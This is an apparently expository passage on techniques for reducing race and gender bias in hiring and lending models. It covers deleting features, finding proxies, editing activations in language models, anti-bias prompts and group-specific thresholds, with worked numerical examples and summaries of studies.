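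A company may even attract federal attention for correcting its model. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes a proposal in which the FTC objects to companies that steer an AI system's outputs away from its stated or expected objectives. The FTC cites Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discriminatory outcomes, as an example of pressure to do this. A national lender could therefore face a claim in New Jersey for leaving a gap alone and questions from the FTC about how it closed one. The least risky repairs are those that make predictions more accurate for everyone, such as correcting the default records or adding rent payments. If the lender discounted an accurate measure of income because the history behind it was unjust, it would find it much harder to satisfy both New Jersey and the FTC.

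## Removing features from the inputs

Most teams first consider withholding the protected attribute from the model, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. A team can keep the existing model and enter the same value for everyone, such as by marking every applicant as male, but more often it deletes the column and retrains the model on the old cases. How much of the gap between groups remains depends on how well the other features reveal group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls the approach ineffective because proxies remain, but that is too strong as a general rule, since in some data the other features reveal very little about the group.

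### How weak clues add up

Suppose three features each predict an applicant's sex correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is right when all three predictions are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6%. Five such features reach 94.2%, and 101 features that are each right only 60% of the time reach about 98%. Real features carry overlapping information, so each one adds less, but a flexible model can combine hundreds of them.

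When sex is removed from the inputs, how much of an old penalty a retrained model can reproduce depends on how accurately the other features identify sex. Suppose past managers marked every woman down by 10 points, half the applicants are women, and the other features are related to the ratings only through sex. If those features correctly identify the sex of 80% of women and 80% of men, then 80% of the people whose features look female are women, and the past ratings of that whole group are 8 points too low on average. For people whose features look male, the average is 2 points. The retrained model learns these averages, so women lose 6.8 points on average and men lose 3.2. The gap is 3.6 points instead of 10.

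The share of the gap that remains is (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy with which the remaining inputs predict sex. At 89.6% accuracy, 6.3 of the 10 points remain, and at 98%, 9.2 do. Deletion also shifts some of the disadvantage to men. At 80% accuracy, one man in five loses 8 points because he resembles the women in the records.

*Small Changes, Big Impact*, the study of anonymized résumés in Singapore, shows clues accumulating in this way. The model Gemini 3 Flash could not tell men from women when the résumés listed only languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was 0.47, and guessing would score about 0.5. Adding school activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. The researchers chose stereotyped cues, such as building PCs for men and baking for women, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

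A clue can also be a word that seems neutral. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. They then removed the names and neutralized gendered word forms. A simple classifier could still identify the name's gender in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini's. It relied heavily on "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The profiles were the same for every name, so the clue came from the language models. The résumés showed almost no sign of whether the name had been Turkish or German.

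Removing gender cues from human writing came close to working. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anesthesiology program. With only the names removed, a trained classifier identified the applicant's gender almost perfectly. The researchers then changed every explicitly male word to its female counterpart and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy for men and its accuracy for women then averaged 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Masking the remaining words that most strongly indicated gender barely lowered this average.

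Alexander and colleagues report accuracies of up to 68% and describe the remaining leakage as significant. A program that always guessed "man" would have been right more often, because 69% of the letters were for men. By the formula above, a guess that is right 57% of the time preserves only about 2% of a penalty. The classifiers were small or old by the standards of 2026, and a newer model might detect more leakage.

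As with race in X-rays, being able to recover someone's sex from a document does not prove that a hiring model uses it. Batista and Chintalapudi (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested more directly whether models use gender cues by changing them on matched résumés. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gender gap in the models' estimates. Descriptions that people associate with men raised the estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. An employer that removed only the names and pronouns would have left the effect of these descriptions in place.

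### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The public account comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project. The team trained its models on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

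Amazon's engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. But according to Dastin's sources, the models could still have found other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. The team had built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and each recognized some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models gave little weight to common programming skills. They favored verbs that appeared more often on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which someone listing gendered words would probably leave out.

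Checking each term individually would not have been enough, because two harmless-looking words can reveal more about a person's gender together than either does alone, and 50,000 terms make about 1.25 billion pairs. Any retraining would also have changed the weights on the remaining terms, so the engineers would have had to start checking again. Comparing the ratings of men and women would have shown whether a gap remained, but not which words caused it.

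Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides being biased, the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case shows that deleting known proxies does not rule out unknown ones. It is weaker evidence about whether engineers could have repaired a model that otherwise worked, although people often cite it as an example of bias that engineers could not remove.

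### Finding proxies inside the program

A broader version of deletion, called suppression in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), also removes every feature that correlates strongly with the protected attribute. These can include useful features such as income. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more precise target. By its definition, a model has proxy use of a protected attribute if the result of some part of its computation is strongly associated with the attribute and changing that result can change the model's output.

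They illustrate this with a bank that receives applications from four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. For simplicity, suppose each zip code contains only one race and the same number of applicants, half of whom are keen to borrow.

| The bank's rule | Approval rates | Proxy use of race? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the two white zip codes | 100% white, 0% Black | Yes |
| Approve one white and one Black zip code | 50% each | No |
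| Approve keen applicants in white zip codes, and only unkeen ones in Black zip codes | 50% each | Yes |

Under the third rule the impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the bank offers Black applicants loans mainly when they are unlikely to accept. The discrimination is in an intermediate step that checks whether the zip code is predominantly Black.

Datta and colleagues measure both conditions. If X is the result of one part of the program and Z is the protected attribute, their association is

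d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 0 when X and Z are unrelated and 1 when each reveals the other exactly. Influence is the probability that a person's decision changes when the result of that part is replaced with the result for a randomly chosen applicant.

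In the third rule, the step that checks for a Black zip code has an association of 1 with race. Substituting a random applicant changes the step's result half the time, and the decision flips whenever the result changes, so the step's influence is 0.5. In the second rule, the step that checks for an approved zip code also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with race is 0.

The association between a proxy and group membership has to hold in both directions. In this example, the full zip code reveals race but is not a proxy, because race does not reveal the full zip code. Without this requirement, almost every model would fail the test, because a large set of inputs nearly always predicts group membership.

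Detection and repair then work as follows:

1. The software goes through every part of the program and calculates its association and influence, using data that records the protected attribute.
2. It lists the parts that exceed a chosen threshold on both measures.
3. A person decides whether each listed use is acceptable.
4. For each unacceptable use, the software tries replacing that part, or an expression near it, with a constant. It keeps the replacement that costs the least accuracy while bringing the association or the influence below the threshold.
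5. The process repeats until no unacceptable use remains above the thresholds.

The third step needs a person because the two measures don't measure whether using a feature is justified. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on Japanese credit applications with gender removed. Its first test, whether the applicant was unemployed, was associated with gender, but they thought a lender might defend it as a business necessity. They also removed gender from Adult, a public dataset of census information on about 48,000 people that records whether each earned more than $50,000. The first test in the tree trained on that data used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife", and they expected a reviewer to reject it.

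In this second tree, the least damaging repair was to replace a test of education further down one branch, which reduced the influence of relationship status enough to meet the threshold. The tree therefore still tested relationship status, which a reviewer would object to, and lost a test of education that the reviewer might have allowed. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that removing the gender information from the relationship column would have been better, for instance by merging "husband" and "wife" into "married".

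The method needs white-box access, meaning access to the program itself. With four zip codes an auditor could try every input and work out the bank's rule, but this is impossible with hundreds of features. Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four seemingly reasonable conditions at once. One of these is that replacing a feature with an exact substitute should not make proxy use disappear. Their own definition depends on how the program is written, so they assume a cooperative developer, since a dishonest one could rewrite the program to hide a proxy.

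They also acknowledge that their software misses cases where many weak proxies scattered through a program have a large combined effect. Amazon's 50,000 terms could easily have produced such a case. Neural networks are too large for the search, so removing group information from one requires working on its activations instead.

Ferrara proposes a test that does not require finding the proxy. An auditor uses feature attribution to explain each of a model's decisions, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from the explanations alone. If the predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. This test can detect scattered proxies, but it will also flag a lender that applies the same income rule to everyone if incomes differ between groups, because the share of each score that comes from income will differ too.

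### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting a proxy for group membership also deletes any other information it contains. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, suggests altering the feature just enough to hide a person's group. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which has an interest in keeping predictive features.

The method first looks for the range of a feature's values in which a group is most concentrated. Average measures of association can miss such ranges. In the Adult data, by one common measure, being Asian or Pacific Islander was more strongly associated with being born in the United States than with being born in China, India or Vietnam. Few people in the data were born in those three countries, so they hardly affect the average, however clearly their birthplace indicates their race.

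Sharma counts a feature as a proxy if the group's share in some range reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence that the lender chooses. In California census data, 11.7% of people belonged to the category "some other race". With B set to 3, the threshold is 28%. Among people without a high-school diploma the group's share was 29%, so education counted as a proxy.

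Deleting education from the inputs of a model that predicted income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead trained a function that calculates a correction from each person's other features and adds it to their education level. One version reduced the group's highest concentration from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. The function needs race data during training but not when the lender uses it.

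Correcting a feature is better than deleting it, but this method tests features one at a time. The other columns may still reveal race when combined, and the correction is a combination of those columns. A lender could pass the test on every feature and still have a model that infers race.

### The gap that merit features carry

Even if a team neutralizes every protected attribute, the features it considers legitimate may preserve much of the gap between groups. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, trained a model on the Adult data and treated a prediction of high income as a decision to advance a job applicant. The inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40, as well as education, weekly hours and type of employment, which Barach classed as merit. For each of 14,653 people in the test data, Barach set the protected attributes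 to a common baseline, scored the person again and flagged the decision if it changed.

The original model advanced women at 0.078 times the rate for men. Correcting every flagged decision raised this impact ratio to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The ratio for race rose from 0.386 to 0.582, and in a similar test on COMPAS data it rose from 0.645 to 0.703. Barach attributes the remaining gaps to merit features, such as education and hours worked in the Adult data, that correlate with the protected attributes. Deleting those two as well would leave the hiring model with little except the type of employment.

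The improvement for women is also smaller than the ratio makes it look. The audit changed 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.9% of all decisions went from rejection to approval. The other 7.1% must have gone from approval to rejection, so the share of people advanced falls from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Combined with Barach's other figures, this implies that the rate for men falls from 18% to about 8%, while the rate for women rises only from 1.4% to about 3.6%. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from turning men down. Barach advises sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer instead of correcting them automatically, which seems right given these numbers.

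### When hiding the group increases errors

Hiding group membership can hurt the disadvantaged group if a feature means different things in different groups. *Hidden Bias* (2020), an interactive essay from Google's PAIR research team, describes a hypothetical college that relies on an interviewer who is accurate except for a bias against students from low-income households. Once enrolled, students do equally well whatever their household income.

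In an example with invented numbers, a college has 1,000 applicants from high-income households and 1,000 from low-income ones, with the same range of ability in each group. Its interviewer gives every low-income applicant one grade less than an equally able high-income applicant.

| Interview grade | High-income applicants | Low-income applicants | Success rate, both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
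| A | 400, of whom 360 would succeed | none | 90% |
| B | 300, of whom 150 would succeed | 400, of whom 360 would succeed | 73% |
| C | 300, of whom 30 would succeed | 300, of whom 150 would succeed | 30% |
| D | none | 300, of whom 30 would succeed | 10% |

The college has 800 places. A model given only grades admits all 400 applicants with an A and has to fill the other 400 places at random from the 700 applicants with a B. A model also given household income learns that a B for a low-income applicant is worth as much as an A for a high-income one, and admits the 400 applicants in each of those two groups.

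| | Income hidden | Income included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-income applicants admitted | 571 | 400 |
| Low-income applicants admitted | 229 | 400 |
| True positive rate, high-income | 83% | 67% |
| True positive rate, low-income | 38% | 67% |
| Admitted students who succeed | 651 of 800 | 720 of 800 |

Hiding income makes the college reject many more of the able low-income applicants and lowers the success rate of the students it admits. If the college instead deleted the interview grade and admitted people by lottery, it would treat the two groups equally, but only about 432 of the 800 would succeed.

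Including the group helps here because the label is sound and only the interview is biased. Google PAIR gives the opposite case, in which a sexist college culture lowered women's grades, so a model that knows each applicant's gender will reproduce that bias. A team therefore needs to know whether the bias is in the features or the label before deciding whether to hide group membership.

The law may also rule out this repair. A college can usually consider household income, but a US employer that gave its model each applicant's race to correct for a biased interviewer would risk a claim of disparate treatment. Correcting the interview would be safer, for example by having a second person grade the interview transcript without knowing who the applicant is. To discover the problem, the college has to compare the two income groups' success rates at each grade, which are 50% and 90% at grade B.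 A team that removes a protected attribute from its model should therefore keep a separate record of it for testing, where the law allows.

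## Editing group information out of the model's internals

A team that deletes clues about an applicant's group from a résumé has to know what the clues are, and a résumé can contain more of them than anyone could list. But a neural network may combine many of these clues internally. If a name, a college and a hobby all change the same part of the network's calculations, the team can alter that part and leave the résumé unchanged.

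### Directions among the activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Google's small Gemma 2B model has 18 layers, and each of its activations contains 2,048 numbers. A single number seldom means much, but the whole list can be treated as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts, including race and gender, roughly correspond to directions in that space. For example, activations for texts about women tend to lie further along a certain direction than activations for texts about men.

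Affine concept editing, which Thomas Marshall, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose developed in work on why models refuse requests, moves every activation to a neutral position along such a direction:

1. Run texts about each of two groups through the model and compute each group's average activation.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the position of each average along u, and take the midpoint b.
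4. Replace each new activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction, found by multiplying each number in v by the corresponding number in u and adding the results.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the group averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0). The direction is then (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 1. An applicant with the activation (2.5, 0.4) is 1.5 beyond the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.5 from the first number and leaves the second unchanged, giving (1, 0.4). Every other applicant also ends up with a first number of 1.

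A cruder edit, ablation, sets the position to zero. This does little harm if zero is close to the usual values. But if the group averages were 40 and 42, the midpoint, 41, would be an ordinary value, while zero would be so far from what the later layers normally receive that they might produce nonsense.

### What a linear edit guarantees

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its average score for a group is therefore the score of the group's average activation. If two groups have the same average activation, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that when the averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss (a family of penalties that includes the usual ones).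 The converse is also true, so a linear edit has to make the averages equal.

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives a formula that makes the groups' average activations equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. The formula accounts for correlations among the numbers in an activation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the numbers are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1, the best edit is to remove one direction.

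The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, and only on the data the team used to compute the edit. Suppose the second number in the example is always 2 or −2, equally often, for people in group A, and always 0 for people in group B. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it. But the number's absolute value always reveals the group, and the later layers of a neural network can easily compute it, so the model could still use group membership after a perfect linear edit.

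An earlier attempt failed in a similar way. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. Afterward "programmer" was no closer to "man" than to "woman". But in 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that stereotypically female words still clustered together and a classifier could recover most of the old associations from the edited embeddings.

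Newer methods also try to remove group information that nonlinear classifiers can detect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested one on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. After the edit, classifiers guessed gender correctly 57–63% of the time, depending on the language model, and still identified the person's profession 70–81% of the time. An earlier nonlinear method preserved less information about profession when it left a similar amount of information about gender.

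### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Editing activations takes some engineering, so most employers would first try adding an instruction to the prompt. This had worked in early studies. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked in more realistic conditions.

They gave language models real résumés from IT workers, changing the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview each one. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The instructions worked in the simple version of the test, where four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, all had racial gaps below 2 percentage points.

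Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job locations and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. With the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the realistic tests the gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction produced 15. The gaps always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity language that came from Meta's page made little difference.

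Other small changes had effects an employer could hardly have predicted. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning, either through a keyword search or when GPT-4o reviewed it. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one pair, the explanation described a military IT background as transferable experience for Tamika Williams but as a weakness for Todd Baker. These findings agree with those of *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which used some of the same résumés.

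Other researchers have found instructions just as unreliable. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, told Gemma 2B not to discriminate in university admissions. Their measure of racial disparity rose by 45%, and the acceptance rate fell by 25 points. Another instruction made the model reject everyone, and several made LLaMA 3.2 3B accept everyone. A model that gives everyone the same answer shows no racial disparity, so a team testing an instruction should also check the acceptance rate.

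*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese résumés. Women's names raised scores by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the effect, but the design nearly guaranteed this, because the paired résumés differed only in the name. The software replaced each name with a placeholder, which unexpectedly caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests.

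The direction of the bias isn't fixed either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favor non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to penalize the same candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's models favored white candidates by 2.1 points in 2023, favored Black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, and had no measurable gap in 2026. A repair that gives one group a bonus could therefore be wrong by the next model release. If the team instead moves everyone to a midpoint, it doesn't need to know which group the model favors.

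### The edit in realistic hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks used short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit to compute directions for race and gender in the four open-weight models. They then applied affine concept editing to every token in every layer and tested the edit on the real résumés. Testing on different texts made the test harder, because an edit that worked only on texts like the scenarios would have failed.

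The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most of the realistic tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. When the résumé had no name and the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, unedited models favored candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this preference, even though the researchers had computed the direction for race from other texts.

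The costs differed between models:

| Model | General knowledge test, before and after | Candidates accepted in realistic test, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The loss was small for three of the models and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. Simple ablation left both Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

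Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the increase in Gemma-3 12B. Even with a 15-point gap, the favored half of the candidates would have had an acceptance rate of only 61% before the edit. Afterward the average for all candidates was 67%, so the model had become more lenient overall.

The edit made Mistral stricter. If its rates come from the test with the 11-point gap, it had accepted about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white ones. After the edit it accepted about 33% of both. The gap closed because the model rejected more Black candidates, and the acceptance rate for white candidates did not rise. An employer might be content with equal treatment at a lower rate, but should know that the edit reached it by accepting fewer Black candidates.

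Another reason to rely on these tests more than on the theory is that the linear guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this edit. To limit the damage to Gemma-3, Karvonen and Marks divided each number in the difference between the group averages by that number's standard deviation before scaling the direction. This changes the direction, so the edit may not make the two averages exactly equal.

### Where edits have failed to carry over

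Karvonen and Marks had a reason to test whether their directions would work on unfamiliar text, because Nguyen and Tan had found that a similar edit often failed on such text.

Nguyen and Tan had Gemma 2B decide on invented university and job applications in which the applicant's name suggested their race (Asian, Black, Latino or white). In admissions, the model accepted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants with the same qualifications. The researchers then searched for a set of directions in the model's activations, called a subspace, that represented race. To test a candidate subspace, they copied its values from one applicant's activation into another's and checked whether the decision changed as it would if they had swapped the names. The best subspace for admissions had 500 dimensions and produced the expected decision 85% of the time. To remove the bias, they replaced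 each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races.

Their disparity score is 0 when an application gets the same decision under all four races, and 50 at most.

| Test | Disparity before | Disparity after | Change in acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 points |
| Hiring, with a subspace found in hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 points |
| Hiring, with the admissions subspace | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 points |
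| Admissions, written as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 points |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 points |

In the original admissions test, most of the improvement came from accepting more Black and Latino applicants, and the subspace also worked for hiring. But when the researchers presented the same information as a bulleted list, the edited model accepted fewer than 4% of applicants. When they stated the applicant's race in the prompt, the edit sharply reduced disparity, but replacing the entire activation with an average worked nearly as well, so the reduction is no evidence that they had located the model's representation of race. The results for LLaMA 3.2 3B were weaker still.

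Nobody has established why Karvonen and Marks had more success. Their models were about four to fourteen times as large as Nguyen and Tan's, and may represent race more consistently. They also edited every layer, using one direction per attribute, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions in a single layer. An employer that changes its prompt or application form should repeat the tests.

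Later work on other kinds of models has had mixed results. Askari and Golnari had some success with chest X-rays, but *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports a failure in speech recognition. The researchers moved the activations of speakers from groups with high error rates toward those of other groups, then used a classifier to check which group the activations resembled. In one experiment, the classifier showed a large and lasting shift, but the share of words the model got wrong fell by only 0.44 percentage points. In another, the shift was almost complete at first but faded in later layers, and errors rose slightly. The method also required each speaker's true group, which a speech recognizer wouldn't normally have. Affine concept editing avoids this because it applies the same formula to everyone.

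### Removing features that a person can read

A direction computed from group averages can include any difference between the groups, so nobody sees exactly what the edit removes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to let people see what they were choosing to remove. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Many of these features are active on a recognizable kind of text, such as female pronouns. The approximation misses 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

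The researchers tested this on a deliberately flawed dataset containing only the male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios. They trained a classifier, built on a small language model, to distinguish the two professions. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so the classifier could match the labels by learning either one. The researchers identified the 67 features that most affected its answers, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. They then set those 55 to zero.

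| Classifier | Correct on profession | Agreement with gender | Correct for the worst-served group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These figures come from a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The repaired classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had no labeled examples of male nurses or female professors to train on. A person decides which factors are acceptable, as with Datta and colleagues' method for finding proxies.

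However, the test was too easy to show that the method is necessary. A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the group with the lowest accuracy. This simple deletion worked because most of the gender information was in individual words. The post criticizes the dataset, not the method, and notes that later studies got promising results on harder datasets. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched the original results with fewer features and less computing time, but it used the same biographies of nurses and professors, so it doesn't answer this criticism.

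In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature in two Gemma-2 models that was active on the words "African American" and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they strengthened this feature while the models processed hospital notes, the share of patients classified as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. The models' explanations never mentioned race. Strengthening the corresponding feature for white patients had much less effect.

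When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, in which the models had to reason about a patient's notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias. Ahsan and Wallace concluded that such features may be more useful for finding bias than for correcting it.

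A team can't always tell from a feature's label what changing the feature will do. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers adjusted 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The feature's label described the texts that activated it, not its effect on the model's answers. Strengthening either of two other features, labeled as neutrality and multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories measured, and the multiple perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

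### What an edit leaves in place

All these edits require access to the model's internals. As Hoffstedde and colleagues point out, an employer that uses a commercial model through its developer's interface can change the prompt or the résumé but not the activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could edit only the open-weight models. For closed models, the developer would have to make the edits.

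Karvonen and Marks also treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female. The averages of two groups differ along only one direction, but the averages of four groups can differ along three. Combinations of attributes are also harder to edit out. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which favors white men and Black women over white women and Black men, has one number in its activation that is 1 for the favored groups and −1 for the others. That number has the same average for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, so neither a race edit nor a gender edit would change it.

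An edit also leaves in place any attribute it didn't target. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. An employer that edited out only race and gender would keep the disability penalty. The method in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) doesn't use labels for protected attributes and instead removes directions derived from people's written profiles. Its effect was strongest when it removed 50 directions, but removing that many makes it harder to know what else the edit took out.

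The most important limit is in how researchers measure success. Using matched pairs, Karvonen and Marks showed that the edited models treat the same résumé almost equally under different names. But a model can pass that test and still produce a large gap between groups, like the lender's model that rewards long employment. Editing out the applicant's group may not change the weight the model gives to employment history.

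The lender could try to erase everything in the activations that a linear classifier could use to tell the groups apart, including what employment history reveals. This has a drawback whenever the groups have different base rates, as He and colleagues prove. In the lender's data, 74% of group A and 59% of group B would repay. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who don't, in both groups. The group averages are then 0.74 and 0.59, so the score gives information about group membership. After perfect linear erasure, the averages must be equal. If the score still separates repayers from defaulters by 1 point in each group, it must average 0.15 lower in group A than in group B for people with the same outcome. Otherwise, it must separate them by different amounts in the two groups or stop predicting repayment at all.

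He and colleagues observed this in chest X-rays, where they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, a classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, and a linear classifier predicted the diagnosis less accurately. Their alternative removes only the linear differences between groups among people with the same outcome. It recovered most of the lost accuracy and left about as much information about the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did. For the lender, this method would keep the part of the gap that comes from the difference in recorded repayment.

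## Adjusting scores and thresholds

A lender that can't inspect its model, or that has edited the model and still finds a gap between groups, can change how it uses the scores. This is called post-processing, and it usually means giving each group its own threshold. To set the thresholds, the lender needs only each past applicant's score, group and recorded outcome, so it can use the method on any model that produces scores, without knowing why the gap exists.

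### Matching error rates after training

Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed the standard version of this adjustment, which has two possible targets. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so reliable borrowers from groups A and B are equally likely to get a loan. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues prefer both targets to equal selection rates, because even a perfect model would select groups at different rates whenever their base rates differed.

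The method works like this:

1. For each group, try every possible threshold on the past cases and record the true and false positive rates. Plotted against each other, these rates form the group's ROC curve.
2. Decide how costly each kind of error is, here a loan to someone who defaults and a refusal to someone who would repay.
3. For equal opportunity, find the thresholds that give both groups the same true positive rate at the lowest total cost. For equalized odds, find the cheapest combination of true and false positive rates that both groups can reach.
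4. When a new person applies, look up their group and apply that group's threshold to their score.

The third step sometimes requires random choices. The lender's model has only three score bands, so moving the threshold gives group A a true positive rate of 60.8%, 89.2% or 100%, and group B 30.5%, 66.1% or 100%. The two groups' rates match only if the lender approves everybody or nobody. To match them at a rate in between, the lender has to approve some people in a band and refuse others with the same score. Using the score alone, it can only choose between them at random.

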